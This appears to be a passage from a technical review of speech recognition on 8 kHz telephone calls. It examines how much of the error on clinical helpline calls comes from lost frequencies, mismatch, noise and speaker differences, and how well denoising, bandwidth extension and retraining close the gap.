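A recogniser can learn to handle speech that lacks the upper frequency bands. Li, Yu, Huang and Gong (2012), in *Improving wideband speech recognition using mixed-bandwidth training data in CD-DNN-HMM*, trained a neural network on wideband and narrowband voice-search recordings, treating the upper bands of the narrowband speech as missing values. The same network could then recognise both kinds of speech, and adding the narrowband recordings also improved its accuracy on wideband speech.

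Mac, Cui and colleagues (2019) came closer to separating the causes in *Large-Scale Mixed-Bandwidth Deep Neural Network Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They had 1,150 hours of wideband English, including news broadcasts, dictation and meetings, and 2,300 hours of telephone speech. They trained recognisers of the same design on different versions of this material. They then tested each one on four wideband and four telephone test sets, converting the sampling rate where necessary. The table gives average word error rates.

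| Training speech | Wideband test sets | Telephone test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Wideband, at 16 kHz | 17.2% | 25.0% |
| The same wideband speech, reduced to 8 kHz | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| Telephone speech, at 8 kHz | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Wideband and telephone speech together, at 16 kHz (larger network) | 17.5% | 17.4% |

The first two recognisers were trained on the same speech. Reducing both the training and test recordings to 8 kHz raised the error rate on the wideband test sets from 17.2 to 20.1 per cent. The lost frequencies account for this rise of about 2.9 points. Mismatch can't explain it, because the second recogniser was trained only on 8 kHz speech. The error rate rose on all four test sets, by between 1.8 and 4.7 points.

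On the telephone test sets, matching the sampling rate made no difference to the average error rate. It was 25.0 per cent both for the recogniser trained on 16 kHz audio and for the one trained on the same audio reduced to 8 kHz, but 17.8 per cent for the one trained on real telephone speech. The sampling rate can't explain the 7.2-point improvement, because the telephone speech was also 8 kHz. Mac and colleagues suggest that the kind of conversation may matter. The telephone training set was also twice as large and contained the sounds of real phone lines.

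The individual test sets support that explanation. On Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between strangers, training on telephone speech cut the error rate from 26.0 to 13.5 per cent. But Switchboard recordings made up 2,000 of the 2,300 hours of telephone speech used for training. On calls to a commercial help desk, the two 8 kHz recognisers had almost equal error rates, at 12.9 and 12.8 per cent.

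The recogniser trained on both kinds of speech did nearly as well as those trained on only one, or slightly better. Recognisers have changed a great deal since 2019, but the experiment suggests that the mismatch between training speech and telephone audio can be avoided.

### Current recognisers on filtered speech

More recent tests usually run an existing recogniser on filtered audio, so they measure the effects of lost information and mismatch together. Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) report the test most relevant to the helpline calls in *Factors affecting ASR performance*. They tested IndicConformer and a version of Whisper large-v3 adapted to Hindi on the Hindi test sets of Kathbath and FLEURS, which the helpline study also used as clean speech.

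The researchers first removed everything above 3,400 Hz and reduced the recordings to 8 kHz, without a codec. Accuracy stayed close to that on the original 16 kHz audio. When they passed 8 kHz speech through the GSM codec of 2G phones instead, accuracy fell consistently. The compression therefore seems to have reduced accuracy more than the band limit did. They show these results only as a graph, so it's hard to say exactly how many points separated the band-limited recordings from the originals.

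The paper's conclusion gives a different impression because it names bandwidth as the most critical audio factor. But it treats the GSM test as the narrowband case and groups the simulated 3G test with the wideband ones, although the 3G audio stopped at 3,400 Hz, so the individual results are a better guide. Those results still come from clean read speech, and the filter left sounds below 300 Hz in place.

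*CIS-BWE* (2025), a paper on rebuilding missing frequencies, reports a recogniser's error rate at three sampling rates on VCTK, a collection of read English. The rate was 2.1 per cent at 16 kHz, 6.14 per cent at 8 kHz and 90.01 per cent at 4 kHz, which leaves nothing above 2,000 Hz. The test used DeepSpeech 0.9.3, an old recogniser that may have been unusually sensitive to the change. The rise of about four points between 16 kHz and 8 kHz is small compared with the helpline gap, but it means nearly three times as many errors.

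The simulated calls in TeleASR-Amharic produced much larger losses. Marilign and colleagues tested each recogniser on several altered versions of their studio recordings, and the alterations affected two of the recognisers very differently.

| Version of the studio recordings | Ethio-ASR-Amharic | OmniASR-LLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.57% | 31.59% |
| Quieter by 15 decibels | 40.59% | 31.81% |
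| Simulated "wideband phone" (200–3,500 Hz) | 49.29% | 84.33% |

The simulated phone call raised the error rate of Ethio-ASR-Amharic, a model built for Amharic, by 8.7 points, and that of OmniASR-LLM-7B, a large multilingual model, by almost 53 points. The audio lost the same frequencies in both cases, so most of the larger rise must come from how OmniASR-LLM-7B handles altered audio.

Noise could explain much of the sharp rise in OmniASR's errors in the telephone simulation, so the narrow band may not be the main problem for these models. Besides narrowing the band, the simulation evened out the loudness and added background hiss and a 50 Hz electrical hum. In a separate test with room noise but no telephone filter, the OmniASR models already had error rates between 64 and 90 per cent, compared with 42.74 per cent for Ethio-ASR-Amharic. To measure the effect of bandwidth, Marilign and colleagues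 would have needed a version with only the telephone filter.

Their headline comparison, between an error rate of 23 per cent for clean speech and 79 per cent for a very bad 2G call, also mixes causes. The 23 per cent figure comes from WAXAL, a different collection of speech. The same recogniser already had an error rate of about 41 per cent on the clean studio recordings used for the call, so about 17 of the 56 points come from the change of recordings.

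Zolkepli's word-timing experiments come closer to separating mismatch from lost information. Putting half the training clips through a simulated telephone made the software's timings 4.0 milliseconds more accurate on two codecs absent from the training. For one of those codecs, narrowband AMR, the average error on TIMIT was still 12.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.5 on clean speech. Adding AMR to the training barely reduced the error, so Zolkepli attributes the remainder to information the codec removed.

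In that experiment, unfamiliarity seems to have caused more error than lost information did, although the gain from training was smaller on real telephone lines. Timing a word is also a different task from recognising it, and errors in the two tasks may not divide between these two causes in the same way.

### People and machines on the same phone calls

If the telephone line removed too much information from the speech, people would also fail to transcribe the same recordings accurately. Researchers tested this in 2016 and 2017, when recognisers were approaching human accuracy on two collections of American telephone speech, Switchboard and CallHome. Switchboard contains conversations between strangers on a given topic, while CallHome contains more casual calls between friends and family.

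*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), from Microsoft, measured the error rates of professional transcribers doing their normal work. Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought people could do better. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), their transcription company had three people transcribe the calls and a fourth check the transcripts. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech.

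| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber after checking, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's recogniser, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

A narrowband line therefore carries enough speech for careful human transcribers, and for a recogniser trained on similar calls, to achieve error rates near 5 per cent. These older results are a poor guide to how a current product would do on a clinic's calls, but they show that **8 kHz audio doesn't in itself impose an error rate of 30 or 40 per cent**, at least for conversational English.

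The Switchboard result overstated how accurately the recogniser transcribes telephone speech in general. Of the 40 speakers in the test, 36 also appeared in the recogniser's training data. An intermediate version of IBM's system had an error rate of 7.2 per cent on Switchboard, but between 9.6 and 12.7 per cent on five other sets of telephone speech.

Moving from Switchboard to CallHome added 1.7 points to the best transcriber's error rate and 4.8 points to the recogniser's. Both collections are telephone speech, so the narrow band is unlikely to explain the increases. Saon and colleagues point to the recogniser's training data, almost all of which resembled Switchboard. Only 15 of the 1,975 hours came from CallHome, so the recogniser had little training on the way people talk to their families.

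Human error rates depend heavily on how carefully the transcribers work. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a study of telephone speech in which very careful transcription had an error rate of 4.1 to 4.5 per cent and quick transcription 9.6 per cent. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) adds that conversation is often ambiguous because speakers shorten and blur their words. Some human errors would therefore remain even on a perfect line.

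These comparisons can also miss information lost over the telephone line. People fill in missing sounds from context, and the people who wrote the reference transcripts also heard the telephone version. If the line made "fifty" sound like "sixty" to everyone, the wrong number could count as correct. TIMIT and NTIMIT avoid this problem because the sentences are known in advance.

Names are especially prone to error because the rest of a sentence rarely shows which of two similar names the caller used. On CallHome, the best transcriber's most frequent errors included confusing "Bentsy" and "Benji" ten times. Clinical calls contain many names of people and drugs.

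### Differences between callers

Error rates also vary widely among recordings that all lack high frequencies. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026), an entry in a contest on Arabic speech, describes recordings from eight countries, all with less than 0.01 per cent of their energy above 4,000 Hz. The word error rate still differed by 39 points between the best and worst countries. Within each country, it was 8.6 points higher for the noisier half of the recordings.

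The contest team attributes the differences between countries to dialect, which is plausible, but eight countries are too few to establish it. The correlation between bandwidth and error rate was −0.14, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.77 to 0.63, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction. The countries may also differ in their speakers or recording equipment. Error rates varied so much between countries that no single rate is typical of narrowband speech.

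The two ends of a call can also differ. *Responsible ASR* (2026) tested recognisers on real 8 kHz customer-support calls in India and scored agents and customers separately.

| Recogniser and language | Agents | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, English | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Whisper large-v3, Hindi | 47.2% | 53.2% |
| Company's own model after retraining, English | 13.0% | 18.4% |
| Company's own model after retraining, Hindi | 16.2% | 24.2% |

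All the audio had the same sampling rate, but the error was 3 to 8 points higher for customers than for agents. Agents repeat familiar phrases and probably use better headsets, and their voices may travel through less of the network before being recorded. A clinic might see the same pattern between staff and patients, and an average over both would then hide the higher error for patients.

Accent affects recognition accuracy in English too. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested recognisers on 129 hours of role-played service conversations in 14 accents. Even recognisers with good average scores performed much worse on some accents than on others.

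Other people's voices can cause more errors than the telephone line. Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, tested Nvidia's Parakeet recogniser on 265 real recordings with a second voice in the background. It got 23.19 per cent of the words wrong, almost entirely because it transcribed the background voice. Basu and colleagues likewise found that competing speech did more harm than anything else they tested. If a relative is talking in the same room during a clinical call, the transcript could include symptoms that the patient never mentioned.

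Real call recordings can also contain patterns that a telephone filter doesn't reproduce. In the call-centre recordings that Zolkepli examined, 51 per cent of the 10-millisecond frames were complete digital silence, whereas the pauses in simulated calls were not completely silent. Zolkepli had trained software on simulated calls to isolate the caller's voice, and it sometimes removed the caller's first words after such a silence. Widening the frequency band would not fix this mismatch between simulated and real calls.

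### Does the 8 kHz channel set a floor near 34 per cent?

Chauhan and colleagues claim that telephone audio limits how much retraining can help. Most of their retrained versions of IndicWav2Vec had error rates of 34 to 35 per cent on the Gram Vaani helpline calls. They describe this as a "soft floor" and attribute it to the mismatch between 8 kHz calls and a recogniser that expects 16 kHz audio.

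Their own results contradict this explanation. The figures below are for the recogniser without a separate language model.

| Training on Gram Vaani calls | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 41.72% |
| Small set of added weights, all calls available at once | 34.62–34.90% |
| Small set of added weights, calls arriving in batches | 34.11–35.02% |
| All the recogniser's weights, all calls available at once | 30.90% |

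All the error rates near 34 per cent come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. When the team retrained the whole recogniser on the same calls, the error rate fell to 30.90 per cent. The telephone had removed the same frequencies in both cases, so the difference of more than 3 points comes from the training method, and the channel can't have set the limit at 34 per cent.

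Mismatch is also a poor explanation for an error floor, because training on telephone calls reduces the mismatch. A recogniser trained on enough 8 kHz speech is no longer mismatched to it. If it then stops improving, the cause must be lost information, some other difficulty in the calls, or a limit of the model or its training. Chauhan and colleagues note that their best LoRA version had not levelled off and might improve with more data.

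The study also lacks the most useful control, which would have been to put Kathbath and FLEURS through a telephone filter and test IndicWav2Vec on the result. Basu and colleagues did this with other recognisers and found little loss. IndicWav2Vec may be more sensitive to the filtering, so their result isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that the band limit explains most of the gap.

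If the narrow band removed as much useful information from the Hindi recordings as it did from the English ones in the experiment by Mac and colleagues, it would add very roughly 3 points to the error rate, about a tenth of the 24- to 30-point gap between clean Hindi and the helpline calls. The true figure could be higher for noisy speech, where the remaining sounds are also harder to hear.

Results from other Hindi calls are also evidence that 8 kHz sampling does not impose a general error floor of 34 per cent. After retraining, the company model in *Responsible ASR* had an overall error rate of 19.0 per cent on 8 kHz support calls. Those callers may have been easier to understand than rural helpline callers, but a floor caused by the sampling rate would have applied to their calls too.

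The 34 per cent error rate is still useful as a practical result. Chauhan and colleagues wanted a method that a clinic could run on a laptop without sending patients' recordings elsewhere. Even after LoRA training, this recogniser might give such a clinic about one error for every three words spoken. Training on the calls helps considerably, but the results don't show how much of the gain comes from reducing bandwidth mismatch and how much comes from adapting to dialect, noise or vocabulary.

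Even full retraining left an error rate of 30.90 per cent, and the telephone line may cause some of that error. The study gives no human error rate for the Gram Vaani test set. If several careful Hindi speakers who know the local dialects transcribed the same three hours and mostly agreed with the reference, the missing frequencies could explain only a small part of the remaining error.

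## Can cleaning or widening the audio before recognition close the gap?

Cleaning or widening the audio probably won't close the gap. In a 2025 test on medical speech, denoising made four current recognisers less accurate in all 40 comparisons. Bandwidth extension has done better, but in experiments on clean English recordings it reduced word error by only 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The narrow band may account for only about 3 of the 24 to 30 points that separate Hindi read aloud from the helpline calls, so even perfect extension would leave most of that gap.

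Both methods are front-end processing, which changes the audio before it reaches the recogniser. They are appealing because a clinic can use them with a commercial recogniser that it cannot retrain.

### How a denoiser works

A denoiser estimates which parts of a recording are speech and turns down the rest. MetricGAN+, a freely available one, does this in four steps:

1. It cuts the recording into short frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame.
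2. A neural network takes these measurements and produces a mask, which is a multiplier for every frequency in every frame. The multiplier is high where the network estimates speech and low where it estimates noise.
3. The software multiplies each measured strength by its mask value.
4. It converts the result back into sound, reusing the phase (the timing of each wave) from the noisy original.

With |*X*(*n*, *k*)| as the measured strength of frequency *k* in frame *n*, and *M* as the mask, the cleaned strength is

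*Ŝ*(*n*, *k*) = *M*(*n*, *k*) × |*X*(*n*, *k*)|

The denoiser's mask may wrongly remove a faint "f" because the sound is itself a short rush of noise. It may also leave scattered patches of noise that sound like faint musical tones.

MetricGAN+ was trained to produce masks that raise two computed scores, PESQ, which estimates how good speech sounds to people, and STOI, which estimates how easily they can follow it. Neither score measures whether a recogniser transcribes the words correctly.

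### How bandwidth extension works

Bandwidth extension estimates the missing high frequencies from the low ones. In *DNN-Based Speech Bandwidth Expansion and Its Application to Adding High-Frequency Missing Features* (2015), Li, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. They made a narrowband copy of each wideband recording by filtering out the upper half of the band, then trained the network to predict the original spectrum from the copy. The network takes 11 frames at a time, the current one and five on either side, so it can use neighbouring sounds in its estimate. It predicts the whole spectrum because an earlier version, which predicted only the missing half, left a break at 4,000 Hz.

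Training aimed to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and true spectra. If the low frequencies fit both an "s" and an "f", the prediction with the smallest expected error is an average of the two, which resembles neither closely. Newer generative models instead produce one plausible version, which sounds sharper but may be the wrong consonant.

Real calls seldom come with a wideband copy that a model could be trained on. The usual substitute is wideband speech with its sampling rate reduced, which Mac and colleagues call "an artificial setup". Training data made this way may lack the effects of the codecs, line noise and handsets in a clinic's calls.

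### Why neither can add information about the words

Upsampling restores no lost information because it calculates every new sample from the old ones. The same limit applies to far more elaborate processing, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality.

Let *W* be the words spoken, *Y* the telephone audio and *Z* the processed audio. The mutual information *I*(*W*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much the telephone audio reduces uncertainty about the words. The processor computes *Z* from *Y* alone, so anyone who already has *Y* learns nothing more about the words from *Z*. In symbols, *I*(*W*; *Z* | *Y*) = 0. The information in both versions together can be added up in two ways:

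*I*(*W*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*W*; *Y*) + *I*(*W*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*W*; *Y*)

*I*(*W*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*W*; *Z*) + *I*(*W*; *Y* | *Z*)

The last term can't be negative, so

*I*(*W*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *Y*)

The processed audio therefore never carries more information about the words than the call did. This also holds for generative models that add random numbers, provided the numbers are unrelated to what the caller said.

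In an invented example, a caller is equally likely to have said "sick" or "thick", and the telephone sound indicates the right word 80 per cent of the time. The sound then provides about 0.28 bits of information, out of the 1 bit needed for certainty. An extension model can turn the unclear sound into a crisp "s" or "th", but the result will be right at most 80 per cent of the time. If the model also produces the less likely sound one time in ten, accuracy falls to 74 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and the information to 0.17 bits.

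When a sound is unclear, the recogniser can rely on the surrounding words. If the processor has turned that sound into a crisp "th", the recogniser may also give it too much weight and override context that pointed to "sick".

A model trained on thousands of hours of wideband speech brings knowledge of how people generally speak, which can help to interpret a call, but an ideal recogniser could apply the same knowledge to the unprocessed audio. The inequality stops applying only if the processor receives other information about the call, such as a recording from a second microphone. Some codecs also send a compact description of the high frequencies with the narrowband speech, but an ordinary narrowband call doesn't include one.

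### Why processing might still help

The inequality limits the best possible recogniser, and real ones perform below that limit. In the invented example, a recogniser trained without telephone audio might be correct only 65 per cent of the time. A processor that made the call resemble the recogniser's training audio could raise that towards 80 per cent without adding any information.

*Speech Audio Super-Resolution For Speech Recognition* (Li, Chebiyyam and Kirchhoff, 2019) reports an Amazon experiment that isolates this effect fairly well. The researchers reduced recordings to 8 kHz and tested several ways of filling the empty upper band for a 16 kHz recogniser. One method used random noise, adjusted in level and slope to match the speech in the lower band. This lowered the word error rate on a collection of single spoken commands from 8.00 to 6.82 per cent. Random noise carries no information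 about which command was spoken, so the gain must have come from making the input look more like the training audio.

On LibriSpeech, a collection of English read aloud, the same method raised the error rate from 12.66 to 13.99 per cent. Filling an empty frequency band can reduce acoustic mismatch or create a new one, and theory doesn't predict which will happen with a given recogniser.

### Denoising medical speech

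The main evidence on medical recordings comes from Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*. They work for EkaCare, an Indian company that sells a medical scribe. EkaCare employees acted out consultations, mostly in English, and professionals transcribed the 500 recordings. The team then made nine noisy copies of each one:

- hospital background noise, with the speech 10, 30 or 50 decibels stronger than the noise
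- short sounds such as equipment beeps and slamming doors, at the same three levels
- white noise, a steady hiss, at three strengths

Four recognisers transcribed the originals and the noisy copies, before and after MetricGAN+ processed them, producing 40,000 transcripts. The recognisers were Whisper large-v3, Nvidia's Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and Parrotlet-a, which EkaCare built for Indian medical English. The scores are "semantic" word error rates, which treat "5mg" and "five mg" as the same.

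Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and sound condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 points. The table shows the rates before and after denoising at the highest level of each kind of noise.

| Recogniser | Hospital background | Short sounds | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82% → 25.83% | 8.0% → 17.68% | 16.19% → 51.11% |
| Parakeet | 10.86% → 16.79% | 10.05% → 13.29% | 15.58% → 27.48% |
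| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.34% → 12.32% | 6.42% → 9.52% | 11.2% → 57.77% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.22% → 9.24% | 3.49% → 6.88% | 7.69% → 22.46% |

The average rise of 7.8 points overstates the typical damage, because white noise accounts for most of the extreme results. The median rise was 3.3 points. The average was 4.3 points with hospital background noise and 2.1 on the original recordings without added noise.

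Denoising also had little room to help. Whisper's error rate on the originals works out at about 6.5 per cent, so the loudest hospital noise had added only about 2.4 points. MetricGAN+ added 17 points, when even a perfect denoiser could have removed only the 2.4 due to noise.

None of this speech passed through a telephone network, so the study doesn't show how the same denoiser would affect a narrowband call. The team added the noise after recording, so the audio lacks the echo of a real ward. Because all 40 comparisons used the same 500 consultations and the same denoiser, they are much weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments.

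EkaCare's own model ranked first of the four recognisers, and the company's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about that ranking. It is less of a problem for the denoising result, because denoising harmed EkaCare's model too. The team published its recordings and code, so others can repeat the test.

### Do other denoisers do better?

Five other systems produced much the same pattern. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) added noise to clean English recordings, processed them and had people and recognisers transcribe the results. The 20 people worked from 30 recordings, in which the noise ranged from moderate to slightly louder than the speech. The figures are for word accuracy, which is 100 per cent minus the word error rate.

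| Listener | Noisy, unprocessed | Best of five denoisers | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Parakeet v2 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| wav2vec2 | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| QuartzNet | 58.2% | 72.7% | 59.7% |

All five denoisers made speech harder to recognise for people, Parakeet and Whisper, but helped QuartzNet, a much smaller recogniser. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the large models had been trained on noisy audio but not on the distortions that denoisers introduce. This would explain why older research often found that denoising helped.

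The denoiser that produced the worst transcripts also had the highest score on a standard estimate of listening quality, so how good a recording sounds does not reliably predict how well a recogniser will transcribe it. However, all five systems, like the version of MetricGAN+ that EkaCare used, were trained on the same collection of noisy speech, VoiceBank-DEMAND. Denoisers trained on more varied material might do less harm.

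SAM-Audio, a large model that separates sounds according to a text prompt, did no better. Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, found that it brought noisy English recordings closer to the clean originals but raised the error rate of Whisper's base model from 10.53 to 21.66 per cent. All five sizes of Whisper got worse in both English and Bengali. However, Whisper's large model had an error rate of 119 per cent on the unprocessed English, against 11 per cent for the much smaller base model. The set-up was probably faulty, so this study adds only modest evidence against cleaning the audio first.

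### What happens on a phone line

Zolkepli ran one of the few tests that include a telephone channel. The test reproduced the line from a recorded call, which had reached an automated agent as 8 kHz audio upsampled to 16 kHz, with faint, even noise above the speech band. Zolkepli played six noisy calls over the reproduced line, with and without a voice isolator, a program that tries to keep only the caller's voice.

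Parakeet got 220 of the caller's words right without the isolator and 120 with it. On a wideband version of the same calls, it got 204 right with the isolator. The isolator's training examples included narrowband calls, but none with noise above the band. Filtering out everything above 3,800 Hz before the isolator raised the count from 120 to 170, still below the 220 without the isolator.

Further training on simulated phone lines helped only in part. On the calls used for development, it increased the number of correct words by 12.8 per cent when there was noise. On the calls held back for the final test, it brought no gain when there was noise, although the number of correct words on quiet calls rose from 428 to 466. Six calls modelled on a single recording show that a processor can fail because of a detail of the line that nobody would hear, but they can't establish how often this happens.

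Isolators are much more useful when someone else is talking near the caller. On the recordings with a second voice, an isolator called VoxLock cut Parakeet's error from 23.19 to 4.99 per cent. Across nine test sets, Zolkepli's own isolator reduced the average error from 46.76 to 14.77 per cent. An ordinary noise remover reduced it only to 38.81 per cent, because it keeps other people's speech as well as the caller's.

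This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The unprocessed recording contained the caller's words, but Parakeet had no information about which speaker to transcribe. The isolator supplies that information by taking a short sample of the caller's voice from the call itself. It can select the wrong person if someone else is louder.

Isolating the speaker's voice can introduce errors when the caller is alone. On clean call-centre recordings with one speaker, Zolkepli's isolator changed the transcript by 5.58 per cent and VoxLock changed it by 2.92 per cent. A clinic that ran such a program on every call would get better results on crowded calls but more errors on quiet ones.

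### How artefacts can hurt more than noise

A denoiser can remove most of the noise and still make a transcript worse because of the distortions it adds. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad Are Artifacts?*, separated the two effects. They made noisy recordings by mixing known speech with known noise, so they could work out exactly what was wrong with the denoiser's output:

denoised audio = target speech + noise error + artefact error

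The noise error is the part of the denoiser's error that can be made by mixing scaled and slightly delayed copies of the original speech and noise. It includes noise the denoiser failed to remove. The artefact error is the remaining part, which no such mixture could produce because it is orthogonal to all of them.

The researchers then turned each part up or down separately and ran a recogniser on the results. Reducing the artefacts lowered the word error rate greatly, while changing the amount of leftover noise made much less difference. They think this is because recognisers are trained on plenty of noisy speech but rarely on artefacts, which vary widely and don't occur in nature. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024) extends the analysis to recordings with competing speakers and also finds that artefacts do more harm than leftover noise or voices.

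The analysis also suggests a very simple repair, which is to mix some of the original recording back in:

new audio = denoised audio + *ω* × original audio

Here *ω* sets how much of the original to add. The original contains only speech and noise, so adding it strengthens the natural part of the signal and leaves the artefacts unchanged. If the natural part has a strength of 10 and the artefacts 2, raising the natural part to 15 improves the ratio between them from 5 to 7.5. Iwamoto and colleagues prove that this ratio always improves if the denoised and original signals are positively correlated, as they are with almost any working denoiser.

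Mixing the original back in also returns some of the noise, so the method depends on noise being the lesser problem. On real recordings from noisy public places, it lowered the error rate by about 20 per cent in relative terms, and values of *ω* from 0.3 to 0.8 worked about equally well. The recordings were not phone calls, and the recogniser was an older type.

### Widening 8 kHz speech

Researchers usually judge bandwidth extension by how it sounds, but a few have measured word error rates on 8 kHz speech. The first three rows below are for recordings that the researchers narrowed themselves, and the fourth, from *CIS-BWE*, is for studio recordings of read English.

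| Study and test speech | Narrowband | Extended | True wideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2015), read news | 8.67% | 8.26% | 8.12% |
| Li and colleagues (2019), single commands | 8.00% | 5.80% | 4.54% |
| Li and colleagues (2019), LibriSpeech | 12.66% | 12.17% | 10.81% |
| *CIS-BWE* (2025), VCTK | 6.14% | 3.9% | 2.1% |

Bandwidth extension helped every time, recovering between a quarter and three-quarters of the loss. The 2015 result comes from only 320 test sentences, so its gain of 0.41 points probably amounts to a couple of dozen words. It is still interesting because a mismatch between training and test audio can't explain much of the gain, as that team trained a separate recogniser for each kind of audio. The extended audio may have contained the same information in a form that was easier to learn from.

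In Amazon's two results, the benefit of bandwidth extension depended heavily on context. Extension recovered 64 per cent of the loss on single commands, which the recogniser had to identify from sound alone, but only 26 per cent on LibriSpeech, where a language model was already resolving many of the doubtful words. Clinical calls contain whole sentences, so 26 per cent may be the better guide, except perhaps when a caller answers an automated agent with one word.

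The CIS-BWE figures need caution. They come from DeepSpeech, the old recogniser that may be unusually sensitive to a narrow band. Extending 16 kHz speech to 48 kHz also lowered DeepSpeech's error, from 2.1 to 1.5 per cent, even though DeepSpeech takes 16 kHz audio and so can't use anything above 8,000 Hz. The bandwidth-extension model must be changing the sound in some other helpful way, which could also account for part of the gain on 8 kHz speech.

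Newer systems have impressive results, but on speech with a narrower bandwidth than a phone call. *UDSS-BWE* (2026) reports a fall in DeepSpeech's error rate from 90.01 to 13.6 per cent on speech sampled at only 4 kHz. *CogSR* (2025) uses an audio language model to guide the reconstruction and reaches an error rate of 4.20 per cent on similarly narrow speech, compared with 12.15 per cent for an earlier system. This kind of guidance could be risky on a clinical call, because the model may add a plausible word that nobody said to the audio, and the recogniser would then transcribe it.

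*High Frequency Safeguard and Weighted Objective Scoring Bandwidth Extension* (2026) does cover the step from 8 to 16 kHz, and reports lower word error rates than other recent methods on recordings of English and French read aloud. None of these newer results comes from real telephone calls.

The test closest to a clinic's calls used 1,228 real 8 kHz recordings of Mandarin-speaking customers telling E.SUN Bank's automated phone system why they were calling. In *Noise-Robust Bandwidth Expansion for 8K Speech Recordings* (2023), Lin, Su and colleagues trained a model to remove noise and widen the frequency band together, and tested it on these recordings. The bank's own recogniser had a word error rate of 24.98 per cent on audio processed by their model and 36.69 per cent on audio processed by a rival model.

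The 11.71-point gap between the two models does not show that extension helps. The paper gives no error rate for the unprocessed calls, so both models could have made the transcripts worse. Its results on English test recordings are more evidence against choosing a processor by how its output sounds. The rival had the better PESQ score, 2.55 against 2.25, but an error rate about 10 points higher.

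### Processors trained for the recogniser

The results are much better when recognition errors guide the training. *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?* (Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) compared several arrangements on real speech from buses, cafés and streets. The recogniser used WavLM, a large model pre-trained on both speech and noise.

| Arrangement | WER |
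|---|---|
| No denoiser | 4.8% |
| Denoiser trained separately | 9.4% |
| Same denoiser, recogniser retrained on its output | 8.8% |
| Denoiser retrained to reduce recognition errors | 3.9% |
| Both retrained | 3.8% |
| Separate denoiser, with some original audio mixed back in | 4.3% |

A denoiser almost doubled the error rate when trained to produce clean sound, but the same design cut it by nearly a fifth when trained for recognition. In simulated recordings, where the team could measure both leftover noise and artefacts, the version trained for recognition left more noise but fewer artefacts. Mixing the original audio back into the denoised audio gave more than half of that improvement in error rate without retraining.

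These results are strong evidence that denoising isn't harmful in itself. But the improvement over doing nothing was less than one percentage point, on read sentences from four speakers and without a telephone line. Whether Amazon's extension model helped on 8 kHz commands also depended on its training goal. When training took no account of the features that recognisers use, the error rate was 11.72 per cent, worse than the 8.00 per cent from plain upsampling. Taking account of those features cut the error rate to 5.80 per cent. That version learned from the same recogniser that was later used to test it, so it might do less well with another. A version that learned only from standard speech features reached 6.27 per cent.

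Mac and colleagues describe training an extension network using the errors of a fixed wideband recogniser. This would suit real calls because it needs transcripts of the calls but no wideband copies. *Downstream-Task-Aware Unified Source Separation* (2026) instead gives a single model separate modes for listening and for recognition. In the recognition mode, the training penalises distortion of the speech more than leftover noise.

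### When it is worth testing

Cleaning the audio is most worth trying on calls with other voices in the background, because an isolator can remove words that the patient never said. General denoising is harder to justify with a current recogniser, although it might help an older one that a clinic can't replace. A clinic that can retrain its recogniser should probably try that first, since retraining cut one model's error on the Indian support calls in *Responsible ASR* from 29.5 to 15.2 per cent.

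Retraining can also remove the need for processing. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) covers speakers whose impaired muscle control makes their speech hard to understand. Processing helped an unadapted Whisper recognise single words, but generally brought no further gain once the researchers had trained Whisper on this kind of speech. Bandwidth extension may be more useful to a clinic with few transcribed calls. In preliminary work, Amazon's researchers found that a narrowband recogniser needed several hundred hours of training speech to match a wideband recogniser that received bandwidth-extended audio.

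Before adding an audio processor, a clinic should check whether its computers already suppress noise. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that computers often do this before an application receives the sound, and turning it off may be the cheapest improvement available. To test a processor, the clinic can run the same real calls through the recogniser with and without it, then compare both transcripts with one that a person made from the unprocessed recording. The clinic should include quiet calls as well as noisy ones and score the patient's words separately.

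A clinic can't use a closed commercial recogniser to train a denoiser directly, but it can still try mixing different amounts of the original audio back into the denoised audio. It should choose the amount using one set of calls and confirm the result on another, because a setting that works on the first set may not help on others.

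## How far does retraining on telephone speech close the gap?

Retraining closed about a third of the gap in word error rate between the Gram Vaani helpline calls and clean Hindi, cutting the rate on the calls from 41.72 to 30.90 per cent. However, it nearly doubled the error rate on read speech. Gentler methods improved the calls less but also raised the error on read speech less. On an easier set of Thai calls, retraining closed most of the gap. Retraining on about 1,300 hours of Korean medical speech lowered one recogniser's error rate on patients' speech by only half a percentage point.

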